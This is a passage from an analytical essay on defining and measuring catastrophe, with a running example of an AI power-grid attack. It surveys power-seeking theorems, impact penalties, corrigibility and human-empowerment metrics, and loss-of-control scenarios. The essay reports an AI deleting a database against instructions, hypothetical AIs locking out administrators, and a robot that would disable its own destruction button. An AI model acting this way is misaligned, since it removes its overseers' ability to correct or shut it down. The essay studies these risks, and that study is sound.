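Turner calls an event a catastrophe for you if it destroys your ability to get what you want, and an objective catastrophe if it does this to many agents with different goals. The asteroid is an objective catastrophe, while the loss of the pebbles is a catastrophe only for the robots and others like them. Tying one's shoes would be a catastrophe for an agent that valued only worlds where nobody had ever tied a shoe. Turner thinks human goals are less fragile because we have many sources of value, and a bad event in one place does not usually stop us from making things better elsewhere. Most catastrophes for us are therefore objective, in Turner's view.

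A catastrophe of this kind need not destroy anything. In one of his examples, a rival seizes a settlement you have built, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. The farmland is as good as before, and the rival could leave and let you have the settlement back. But you can no longer do much with it, because the rival won't necessarily give it back.

The catastrophic convergence conjecture applies this to AI. It holds that if an agent's goals are not aligned with ours, the best way to pursue them will tend to be catastrophic for us because it involves seeking power, meaning the ability to achieve goals in general. Energy, money and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, and an agent that wants as much of them as possible will sooner or later want ours, even if it does not hate us. The conjecture assumes that humanity's long-term prospects remain fairly good as long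 as we keep control of our future, and that the only realistic reason for AI systems to take that control would be to pursue their own goals.

The conjecture describes a tendency, and Turner lists exceptions. An agent whose goal is best served by doing nothing is harmless, and one whose goal is to hurt us is dangerous for a reason other than power-seeking. His example of a catastrophe without power-seeking is an AI system that mismanages the power grid and so triggers a nuclear war. He gave the conjecture a 70 percent chance of being true. He has since added a warning that the essay wrongly treats the rewards used in training as an agent's goals, when rewards shape behavior without necessarily becoming the agent's goals.

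The argument also draws on theorems about power-seeking, most of them from Turner's own research. He notes that they apply to agents that act perfectly and observe everything relevant, which no real agent does. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence.

The claim about control implies that a war which killed tens of millions but left the survivors free to rebuild would be a catastrophe for each of the victims but not for humanity, whose long-term prospects would still be good. Most people would call the war itself a catastrophe, so this definition seems too narrow to cover harms short of a lasting loss of control.

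### Whose abilities, and who has any to lose

The seized settlement shows a problem with the penalty, which measures what the *agent* could achieve. The rival in the example can achieve as much as before or more. A commenter called riceissa made the opposite complaint about Turner's theory, that an AI system would need a detailed understanding of human values to know how its actions affected our abilities. Matthew Barnett replied that a rough list of goals might do, because small errors in a measure of impact should be less dangerous than small errors in what an agent maximizes. Turner's answer is to avoid human values. If the conjecture is right, an agent that does not gain power has no reason to take ours. But such an agent could still hurt people by accident, and the penalty would not count that harm unless the harm also changed what the agent could do.

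Measuring people's abilities directly can also understate the losses of those who have little. Someone who is bedridden, imprisoned or very poor may have few options left, so losing them all can count as a smaller change than a billionaire's loss of half her fortune, which rules out many things she could have done. Kahane's example of a life that ends in extraordinary suffering is harder still. The dying person wants the pain to stop, so her suffering counts as value impact. But it hardly counts if we measure her ability to achieve a broad range of possible goals, because she was about to lose every ability anyway.

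Penalizing gains in ability can also discourage good outcomes. A machine that cured a common disease would greatly increase what people could achieve, and perhaps what the machine itself could achieve. It is reasonable to call this high-impact, but a safety rule that discourages it could deprive people of a large benefit. Turner accepts that his penalty holds back agents with good aims as well as those with bad ones. He would use it on a system that makes paperclips a little more efficiently, and would not expect such a system to secure humanity's future.

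An agent might also keep its own abilities steady while a helper it has built or hired does all the damage. A measure that looks only at the first agent may miss this damage. This is a general weakness of rules that apply to one agent at a time.

### An impact penalty in fourth place

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the penalty as one part of a larger design. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five objectives in order of priority: wait for a person's approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. The objectives' weights differ enough that the agent never gains by sacrificing safety for its task. The fourth objective is attainable utility preservation, adapted for an agent that cannot see everything. It compares how well the agent believes it could achieve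 each auxiliary goal before and after an action.

Ranking the penalty separately avoids some of the trouble with *λ*, because a large task reward cannot outweigh the penalty. Nayebi gives preserving the power supply as an example of an auxiliary goal, but says that the proofs do not require any particular choice of goals. The proofs can therefore guarantee low impact only as the chosen goals measure it, and the penalty does not protect a vase that none of those goals depends on.

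The design also requires every helper agent that the first agent creates to have the same five objectives. But someone might tamper with a copy. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. As of 2025, the methods for estimating impact worked for short chats, but Nayebi expected agents that use tools for hours to need much richer data.

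### Measuring human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) measure people's abilities instead of the agent's and have the agent try to increase them. A revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives most of the formulas from axioms and states that earlier impact measures took the agent's perspective.

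The agent does not try to guess what anyone wants. It considers a wide range of things a person might want, and for each possible goal *g* it estimates the probability *C*(*g*) that she would achieve it if she tried, reduced somewhat for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. Her power, in bits, is:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

If an agent can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals, her power is 3 bits. Because the probabilities are squared, reliable outcomes count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, gives her 0 bits. In the second case she can achieve each of four goals with probability 1/2, so the squared probabilities add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

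Total human power is then:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

The sum runs over people, and a larger *ξ* gives more protection to those with the least power. With *ξ* at 1, two people with two options each contribute 1/2 apiece, for a sum of 1. If the agent takes away one person's choice, she contributes 1 and the other person still contributes something, so the sum exceeds 1 and total power falls however much the other person gains. This addresses the worry about people with little to lose better than any simple count of options could.

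The protection has limits, though. Suppose three people have two options each, so that the sum is 1.5. If one of them is left with a single option and the other two go from two options to eight, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8, or 1.25. A lower sum means more total power, so an agent maximizing total power would make the trade. With *ξ* at 2, gains to three other people could not make up for one person's loss of choice, but gains to four could.

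The formula also takes the list of people as given, so a death counts as losing all one's choices, the same as hopeless imprisonment. If the dead dropped off the list, each death would remove a positive term from the sum and so *increase* total power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise when the measure covers many people. Whether the dead stay on the list seems too serious a question to leave for later, since a designer has to settle it before using the formula.

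The only experiment so far is a small one in a gridworld, where a person stood behind a locked door and a robot could fetch the key. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

Calculations for other simple cases suggest that such a robot would sometimes ask a person to confirm an order. For example, it would ask once if she makes mistakes 10 percent of the time. It would usually let people pause it, but it would also tend to disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if someone pressed the button. It is debatable whether a person who cannot switch off a useful machine has more power or less, and Heitzig and Potham say they are unsure whether to count this behavior as a fault. Nayebi's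 agent, by contrast, is supposed to keep its off switch working however large the benefits of staying on.

### Three weeks without power, by three measures

Electricity is useful for almost every goal, so the power-grid attack has objective impact on everyone in the city. The $1.2 billion of damage does too, because money is also useful for most goals. By Turner's definition, the blackout is a catastrophe for the 60 people who die but not an objective catastrophe, because within weeks nearly everyone else can pursue their goals as well as before.

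The preservation penalty is less helpful here. If the agent runs on computers in another region and none of its auxiliary goals depends on the city, the penalty for shutting down the grid is almost zero. If keeping the power on is one of ten auxiliary goals, each worth 1, the penalty before weighting is up to 0.1, whether 60 people die or nobody does.

We can instead measure impact by what people are able to do. Suppose the city has a million residents, the outage puts half of what each could do out of reach for three weeks, and each of the 60 victims would have lived another 40 years. The outage removes about 28,800 person-years of ability and the deaths remove 2,400, so the outage counts as 12 times as bad as the deaths. However, many people can postpone their plans. If the residents permanently lose only about 4 percent of what they would have done in those three weeks, the two losses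 are equal.

Heitzig and Potham's measure can reverse the result. Suppose each resident can normally achieve any of 1,024 goals, or 10 bits, and the outage halves that number. Suppose also that the dead stay on the list at 0 bits, *ξ* is 1, and we add up the terms in the sum week by week without discounting. The deaths then outweigh the outage by about 43 to 1, because losing every option counts for far more than losing half of a large number. But if we describe the residents' lives more coarsely, with only 16 goals each, the outage outweighs the deaths by 1.6 to 1. The 30 percent chance that the group would have succeeded without the agent reduces the expected losses from the outage and the deaths by the same proportion, so it does not affect any of these comparisons.

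## Severity, spread, duration and reversibility

Weighing the outage against the deaths required assumptions about time, because the outage ended after three weeks, whereas each person who died lost decades of life. Disasters with the same immediate losses can differ greatly in how long their harm lasts. Suppose attacks cut the power to two cities, and within three weeks each outage kills 60 people and destroys $1.2 billion of property. Engineers then restore power in one city. In the other, the attack has ruined large transformers that take two years to replace, so hospitals close, employers leave and half the residents never return. Counting losses at the end of the third week would give the same total for both cities.

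### Scope and intensity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by two properties in *Existential Risks* (2002). Scope is the size of the group at risk, and intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer. His grid has an example for each combination:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
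| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

Probability is a third dimension that one can add to any cell. Other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is likely and if our actions can change its probability.

The power-grid attack doesn't fit into one cell. It is local and endurable for nearly all the residents but terminal for 60 of them, so the choice of cell depends on whether one judges by the typical resident or by those who suffered most. The cells also leave out duration, so a one-year recession belongs in the same cell as a thirty-year one.

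Bostrom later added time to the grid by counting future people as part of the group at risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces this version, which has a "trans-generational" scope for harm to numerous generations and a "pan-generational" scope for harm to almost all future ones. Bostrom's later version also replaces "terminal" with "crushing", which covers a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life as well as death. The new scopes can describe a poisoned river that makes people ill for centuries, but they don't distinguish a week's illness from a year's, since both affect the same generation.

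### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, measure duration directly. They start with a feature of the world, meaning anything that contributes good or bad, such as a headache or the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards. Let *V* be the total value the feature contributes and *T* the length of time it lasts, given that some event occurs. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences the event makes to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

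- Significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- Persistence = *T*
- Contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

Significance is the average value per unit of the extra time that the event brings about. Contingency is the share of the feature's duration that depends on the event. It is 1 if the feature would not have existed without the event and 0 if it would have lasted just as long. When we multiply the three, Δ*T* and *T* cancel, leaving Δ*V*, the change in value that the event causes.

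In their worked example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The event makes the feature present in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Its persistence is then 4, its contingency is 1/2 and its significance is (1 + 8)/2, or 4.5. The product is 9, though adding 1 and 8 gives the same answer more quickly. The three factors are more useful when we can't list the contributions period by period but can roughly estimate each factor. Since events can differ in value by many orders of magnitude, even rough estimates may show which event matters more.

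In the power-grid attack, the feature is the city's lack of electricity, which lasts three weeks. Suppose it kills 20 people a week. Without the agent, the group had a 30 percent chance of causing the same outage, so the expected length would have been 0.9 weeks, and the contingency is (3 − 0.9)/3, or 0.7. Multiplying 20 by 3 by 0.7 gives 42 deaths, the same number of expected excess deaths we found earlier. A much milder effect can be worse if it lasts. If the attack left the grid so fragile that one extra person died each month for 20 years, the same contingency would give 1 × 240 × 0.7, or 168 deaths.

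Uncertainty makes the multiplication easy to get wrong. If a coup is equally likely to lead to 10 years of dictatorship with 1 unit of harm a year or 100 years with 10 units a year, the expected harm is 505 units. Multiplying the average rate of harm, 5.5, by the average duration, 55 years, gives only 302.5, because the longer dictatorship also does more harm per year. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating significance as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration, which is about 9.2 here.

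Their definitions work best when the main effect of an event is to make something last longer. Suppose an agent moves a planned three-week shutdown from spring to midwinter, and 60 people die instead of 6. The shutdown lasts no longer than before, so its contingency is 0 and calculating its significance would mean dividing by zero. They also offer an alternative in which significance is *V*/*T* and contingency is Δ*V*/*V*. The significance is then 20 deaths a week, the persistence is 3 weeks and the contingency is 54/60, which multiply to give the 54 additional deaths. This kind of contingency is harder to estimate because it depends on everything the event changes about the feature. They do not insist on either version.

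### What nobody can undo

An effect that nobody can reverse persists the longest, but people call a loss irreversible for different reasons. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) notes that restoring the earlier state may be physically impossible, as it is after a death, or possible but too expensive or too slow. People can often restore a lost forest, for example, but at considerable cost. Sunstein suspects that such losses lie on a continuum, so we should ask what it would cost to reverse them instead of whether anyone can.

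People may also mean that they have lost something that has no substitute. If engineers replaced a wild river with an artificial watercourse, they might restore the flow of water but not the river's natural origin and history, which were part of what people valued. Sunstein does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect a river, or even to keep up a friendship, but they do not value either in the way they value money.

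A loss can be irreversible in one of these ways and not in another. Nobody can restore a crushed refrigerator, but its owner can buy an identical one. The river is the opposite case, because water flows again but many people would still consider the river lost. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a remedy is enough. For instance, a court can award money to a widow without knowing how much of her loss it makes up for.

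One objection to using irreversibility as a criterion is that every act is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get the afternoon back. Sunstein accepts this and replies that whether an act is irreversible depends on how narrowly we describe it. People who worry about irreversible damage to the environment mean a large and lasting change for the worse. A permanent but minor loss, such as that of a wisdom tooth, doesn't need a special policy.

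This reply seems right, but it means that irreversibility cannot by itself make a loss catastrophic. It makes an already serious loss worse, by an amount that depends on how much of what people valued stays lost and for how long. A definition that lists "irreversible harm" among catastrophic outcomes would therefore also need to set a minimum size for the harm.

### The value of waiting

Irreversibility has a more distinctive role before a decision, when waiting may bring new information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 with the choice between preserving a virgin redwood forest and opening it to clear-cut logging, and Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. Economists call the benefit of waiting option value or, more exactly, quasi-option value. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It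 exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

We can see how it works with two periods and invented numbers. Logging the forest is worth $5 million in each period, starting when the trees come down. Preserving it is worth $3 million in the first period. In the second, preservation will turn out to be worth either $12 million or nothing, with equal probability, and the owner will find out which before the second period begins. Ignoring interest, the owner can expect:

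| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Preserve in both periods, whatever happens | $3 million | $6 million | $9 million |
| Preserve now, then decide | $3 million | $8.5 million | $11.5 million |

Logging is the better of the first two plans. Under the third, the owner waits, then keeps the forest if it proves to be worth $12 million and logs it for $5 million if it doesn't, which averages $8.5 million. That is $2.5 million more than the second plan, and this difference, the option value, makes waiting better than logging now.

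The example also shows why the cost of restoration matters. If the owner could restore the forest for free, logging now would be best, with an expected total of $13.5 million. Logging now remains the better plan as long as restoration costs less than $4 million. If restoration cost more than $7 million, it would never be worthwhile, because having the forest back instead of logging would gain the owner only $7 million ($12 million minus $5 million). The owner would then treat the loss as permanent even though restoration was physically possible.

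Option value doesn't always favor protecting the environment, because precautions can be irreversible too. Judge Richard Posner argued that cutting greenhouse-gas emissions now creates an option to stop global warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein points out that the money spent on the cuts cannot be recovered either, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear energy may create lasting dangers of its own. Fisher thought it unclear, in the abstract, whether uncertainty about the climate was a reason to invest sooner or to wait. Sunstein thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify greater investment, but this conclusion depends on how large they are compared with the irreversible losses from precautions.

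Option value is also a reason for caution before a decision, but it is little help in judging afterwards how bad the outcome was. If the owner logs the forest and preserving it turns out to have been worth nothing, the decision was reckless but the irreversible change did no harm.

### Loss of control, in dollars

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system by severity and persistence. Severity here covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. The researchers chose this approach because they found that definitions of loss of control differ on whether people must have no clear way of regaining control.

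Persistence in this sense concerns whether the event can be interrupted, not whether the damage can be repaired. If an AI system sets off an explosion that kills 5,000 people and engineers then switch the system off, nothing remains to interrupt, so the event has little persistence even though the deaths are permanent. MacAskill and colleagues, however, would say the loss has long persistence.

The playbook distinguishes three degrees:

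- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In one real case, an AI system deleted a company's database after someone had told it to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
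- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

To see which of these people mean by "loss of control", Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price. Half of the prices came from existing estimates for the same or similar disasters, and the rest from rough calculations of their own. The costs ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and they converted each to a score between 0 and 100:

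score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control scores 62 and is set at $1.4 billion, the government's $1 billion threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between this boundary and existential catastrophe, including two engineered pandemics and a war. The other four involved human extinction. Because none fell below the boundary, the paper infers that the term does not cover smaller incidents. That is a lot to conclude from so few scenarios, especially since writers who imagine the future of AI have little reason to describe a minor accident in detail.

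Cost is a reasonable rough guide to both severity and persistence. Wars and pandemics cost more as they hurt more people, and there is evidence that longer blackouts and banking crises cost more than shorter ones. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario has the same score on each axis of their graph. The graph therefore cannot show a low-cost event that is impossible to stop, or a ruinous one that ends within an hour. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them nearly equivalent for these scenarios.

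The logarithm is convenient for plotting but makes the scores easy to misread. A loss of $1 million scores 41 and extinction scores 100, although extinction costs 550 million times as much.

Pricing deaths is harder still. If extinction costs $550 trillion and kills 8 billion people, each life is worth about $69,000. The power-grid attack, with $1.2 billion in property damage, scores 61.6 and counts as a deviation. Adding 60 deaths at $69,000 each raises the total by only about $4 million, which doesn't change the category. If we value each life at $10 million instead, the total becomes $1.8 billion, the score rises to 62.8, and the attack counts as a bounded loss of control. Including the city's lost business might also move it into that category. Stix and colleagues call cost an imperfect proxy and suggest that later researchers measure effects on health or well-being.

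### Catastrophes that accumulate

They also left out human disempowerment, because its nature was too uncertain for their method. This excludes a kind of disaster that some researchers take very seriously, one that can develop gradually without any single AI system misbehaving. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes, which happen through one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a moderate shock makes it collapse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which economies and governments rely less on human work and participation, and so have less reason to serve people's interests. Grey and Segerie list similar dangers, such as the concentration of power and a growing dependence on AI for thinking.

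A definition based on single events can cover an accumulative catastrophe that ends with a shock, but it may misdescribe the cause. Suppose a city spends 20 years replacing its engineers with AI agents and letting its manual controls decay. An attack that would once have killed 60 people now kills 6,000. The definition correctly counts the attack as a catastrophe, but 5,940 of the victims would also have lived if the city had kept its engineers. An investigator who looked only at the day of the attack would miss this.

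Gradual disempowerment may not end in a shock. If people lose 3 percent of their remaining influence over public decisions each year, about half of it will be gone after 23 years. A threshold of 10 percent for any single event would never be met, and officials who compared each year with the previous one would never see a large change. The loss is hard to date even in hindsight. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" for this reason, and accept that we might already be on a path toward it before any damage appears.

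One solution is to measure the change over a stated period against a fixed baseline, much as British officials do for chronic risks. MacAskill and colleagues' framework allows this, because the cause can be a small change in a continuous quantity, such as a project's funding, rather than a distinct event. The framework is less helpful for assigning responsibility, because overdetermination is a problem here too. If more companies hand their decisions to AI systems than are needed to produce the outcome, each company's choice has a contingency of zero.

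Over a long period, a series of steps that could each be undone at the time can end in a situation that nobody can change. Any one company could rehire its managers next month, but a whole economy could not if it had stopped training them. Habit and politics can also make a decision hard to reverse. In a case about American environmental law, Judge Stephen Breyer observed that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it, so an ill-informed decision to start may be hard to reverse even when reversal is physically possible. Sunstein connects this with the loss of options.

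Measuring over decades can make ordinary social change look like a disaster. Most families in rich countries no longer grow their own food, and few could start again quickly, but hardly anyone calls this a catastrophe. They gave up a skill and gained a reliable supply of food, and they can still vote and bargain with the people who provide it. A slow transfer of work to AI systems might turn out just as well. That depends partly on whether people keep enough power to reverse the transfer if it goes badly, which a record of deaths and property damage would not show.

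## Whether catastrophe differs from lesser harm in kind or in degree

Severity, spread and duration are all matters of degree, and none has a natural point at which a bad event becomes a catastrophe. Perhaps a catastrophe is only a very large harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, for instance, arranges biological threats on a single overlapping spectrum from "incidents" through "disasters" and "crises" to human extinction. Others think that catastrophes differ from lesser harms in more than the amount of harm. For disaster researchers, the difference is that a community can no longer look after itself. For some moral philosophers, it is that rules against harming innocent people can be overridden. Researchers who study how people judge risks hold that an accident can matter for what it reveals, even if it kills few people.

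### When a community cannot cope

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli wrote *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters* for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005. In a disaster, as he uses the word, part of a community is damaged and the rest helps. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake destroyed less than 2 percent of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with relatives and friends. Hurricane Hugo, by contrast, destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, so few people there had anyone to move in with.

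Other sources of help also fail in a catastrophe. The 2004 tsunami killed nearly all the medical staff in some Indonesian towns. Small towns on the Mississippi coast would normally have turned to New Orleans for help after a hurricane, but Katrina had flooded 80 percent of the city. A catastrophe also stops work, school, transport and electricity everywhere at once. In a lesser disaster, some of ordinary life continues. On the afternoon of the 1994 Northridge earthquake, 12,000 people in the Los Angeles area went to the horse races.

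Quarantelli adds that in a catastrophe, national news coverage is heavier and spreads more rumors, and national leaders have to do more than visit. These two differences look more like reactions to a catastrophe than part of what makes it one. He also notes that in both kinds of event, individuals rarely panic and neighbors help each other. The differences appear mostly in organizations, which in a catastrophe are slower to work out what has happened and find it harder to coordinate.

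In 2009 the United Nations' definition of a *disaster* required losses that exceed a community's ability to cope using its own resources. Quarantelli puts the start of a catastrophe close to this threshold. *Definition: Disaster* (UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, 2017) dropped the requirement. The current definition covers serious disruption "at any scale", with a note that the effects may test or exceed the capacity to cope.

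Pandemic researchers apply the same criterion to the whole world. *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a 2017 announcement from Johns Hopkins University, describes sudden, extraordinary and widespread disasters that governments and the private sector together could not control. The definition gives no number of deaths. In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues agreed that deaths should not be the only measure, since a disease that disables people for years might do more damage than one that kills them. But they objected to "sudden", because several small outbreaks, or a slow decline in a population's health, could add up to a catastrophe.

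There is a good causal argument that losing the ability to cope makes a real difference. Suppose a city's hospitals can treat 1,000 badly injured people, and that 5 percent of treated patients die, compared with half of untreated ones. An earthquake that badly injures 1,000 people then kills 50, while one that injures 2,000 kills 550, which is 11 times as many deaths from twice as many injuries. *No Place to Hide?* describes the same effect on a larger scale, in which a pandemic leads to the collapse of health care, broken supply chains and famine, and the final toll far exceeds the deaths from the disease.

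However, the 550 deaths already include those caused by the hospitals' failure. The failure is a separate reason to call the earthquake a catastrophe only if it is bad in some other way. It may be, because survivors of a breakdown of public order lose security and trust, which a death toll doesn't measure. But these losses are more harms to add to the total, and they too come in degrees.

The criterion can also classify events with the same death toll differently. If a blackout kills 60 people in a rich country, crews and generators arrive from elsewhere and the hospitals keep working. If it kills 60 people on a poor island with one clinic, it may overwhelm everyone who could have helped. The blackout would then count as a catastrophe only on the island, although each victim lost just as much in both places. Palmer and colleagues accept a similar consequence when they say that fragile public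 health systems could turn manageable biological risks into catastrophic ones.

This is reasonable for planning a response, which was Quarantelli's purpose, because the island needs outsiders to take over and the rich country doesn't. But it is a poor measure of how bad an event was. By that standard, every measles outbreak would be a catastrophe in a country where hospitals are always full, while a country with enough mortuaries and spare doctors could lose 10,000 people without having a catastrophe.

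The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people but left most of New York's homes, hospitals and public services intact. By Quarantelli's criteria they were probably a disaster, which is how some of the scholars he mentions classify them, but most people would call them a catastrophe. COVID-19 raises the opposite difficulty. *For the Good of the Globe* puts worldwide excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at around 15 million and stresses how badly states coordinated, which sounds like a disaster beyond collective control. Yet it treats the pandemic as small beside the biological catastrophes that may still come, which means it is using "catastrophe" according to the size of the harm, whatever the formal definition.

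The power-grid attack meets some of Quarantelli's criteria. It interrupts nearly every activity in the city, and neighboring towns cannot help much if they are on the same grid. But it leaves the houses standing and the officials alive.

### Where moral rules give way

A moral constraint is a rule against doing certain things to people even when breaking it would produce more good. Most people who accept constraints think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give her organs to five others. It is harder to believe that nobody may kill one innocent person to save an entire city. Robert Nozick built the political theory of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on constraints. In a footnote, he asked whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

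One answer comes from threshold deontology, the view that moral constraints hold until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough. Past that threshold, the consequences determine what is right. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends this view, and thinks it plainly false that we should allow a nuclear war rather than kill or torture one innocent person. If he is right, a catastrophe differs in kind from lesser harm because it changes what people may do to prevent it.

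Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) has a version of the threshold that doesn't depend on counting deaths. Walzer holds that armies must never deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an exceptionally horrifying kind. His main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it stood nearly alone and a Nazi victory seemed close. The emergency had passed long before the bombing reached its height, so Walzer condemns most of it. He admits that a person may not kill an innocent bystander to save her own life, and finds it hard to explain why a political community may do what its members may not. His answer depends on the special value of a community that outlives its members, so readers who doubt that value will also question where he sets the threshold.

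Larry Alexander argues in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000) that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If we may kill one person to save 1,000, why not to save 900, or why not require 2,000? He also objects that a threshold could give us a reason to put more people in danger. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger. We may not kill an innocent person to save them, but if one more person wanders into danger, we may, and all 1,000 will live. We could therefore save everyone in danger by first pushing a bystander into danger with them.

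Moore replies to the charge of arbitrariness by comparing the threshold to a heap. Nobody can say exactly how many stones make a heap, but three stones are not a heap and a million are. "Catastrophic" is vague in the same way. If an event that kills 10 million people is a catastrophe, it seems that one that kills 9,999,999 is too, but repeating this step would eventually lead to the absurd conclusion that a single death is a catastrophe. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in this reasoning. Some say that the word has no definite application in a middle range of cases, and others, including Timothy Williamson, say that there is an exact boundary which we can't know. On either view there can be clear cases at both ends, so vagueness does not prove that catastrophe differs from lesser harm only in degree.

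Lawmakers can also manage vagueness, because they need a specific number but any number within the unclear range will serve. New York's statute uses 50 deaths or serious injuries, but 40 or 60 would have worked as well, much as a voting age of 18 could have been 19.

Uncertainty about where the threshold for catastrophe lies is more troubling when permission to kill depends on it. Someone who kills one person to save 1,000, believing that this is enough, has either averted a catastrophe or committed a serious wrong, and may have no way to find out which. One could reply that wrongness fades gradually, so a killing just short of the threshold is only slightly wrong. That makes the threshold's exact location less important, but it is odd to call killing an innocent person slightly wrong. Gradual wrongness also doesn't answer the objection that adding a bystander to those in danger could make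 killing permissible, since each extra person still brings us closer to that point. A better answer is to exclude from the count anyone we endangered to reach the threshold. This seems right, although it doesn't explain why someone who wanders in by accident should make so much difference.

Another defect of a fixed threshold is that if consequences alone decide once 1,000 lives are at stake, we may kill 999 people to save 1,000. A sliding scale avoids this by raising the threshold for more serious wrongs. If we need to save 1,000 people for each one we kill, killing 999 would require saving 999,000. The threshold for lesser wrongs is much lower, so we may break a promise to meet someone for lunch if an injured stranger needs a ride to the hospital.

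The sliding scale is the more plausible view, but it weakens the case for a difference in kind. Suppose an engineer could have stopped the power-grid attack by breaking into a locked substation. Nearly everyone would let her do it to save 60 lives, but few threshold deontologists would let her kill an innocent guard. The blackout is past the threshold for burglary and far below the one for killing, so whether a harm passes a threshold depends on the rule in question. We could reserve "catastrophe" for harms large enough to override the strictest rules, which would be a principled but very demanding use of the word.

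### What an accident reveals

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody directly, but it led to costly new rules for reactors across the United States and did lasting damage to public confidence in nuclear power. Train crashes that kill dozens of people usually have no comparable effect.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, explain this difference by treating accidents as signals. An accident's impact on society depends largely on what it suggests about the future, so one that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if people come to think that more and worse accidents are likely. Researchers had proposed formulas that calculate social impact from the number of deaths alone. Slovic and colleagues recommended replacing them all with models of the events an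 accident is likely to set off.

We can work out the signal value of the power-grid attack with invented probabilities. Suppose officials think there is a 90 percent chance that AI agents are fairly safe, in which case such an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a 10 percent chance that they are dangerous, in which case the yearly chance is 50 percent. At 60 deaths per attack, the officials expect about 3.5 deaths a year. If an attack happens in the first year, the probability that agents are dangerous rises to about 85 percent, and the expected toll to 25.5 deaths a year. A winter storm that killed 60 people would hardly change estimates of the danger from storms, because meteorologists have records of so many.

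This explains why officials should investigate the attack more thoroughly than the storm, but it doesn't show that the attack was worse. If the agents are dangerous, they were just as dangerous the day before the attack, so the attack did not cause the further 22 deaths a year that officials now expect. By revealing the danger, the attack may allow people to prevent those deaths. On a counterfactual account, the information would then be one of the attack's few benefits.

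The reaction to a signal can also do harm. Palmer and colleagues warn that fear might lead governments into ill-conceived responses to something that only looks like a global catastrophe. An assessor should add the damage from such responses to the total when it occurs, but some of the blame belongs to whoever overreacted. The strongest signal may come from an event that harms nobody. If an agent gained control of a power grid and an operator cut it off a second before it caused a blackout, officials would learn nearly as much as from the blackout itself, though nobody would call the near miss a catastrophe.

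### Deaths together and deaths apart

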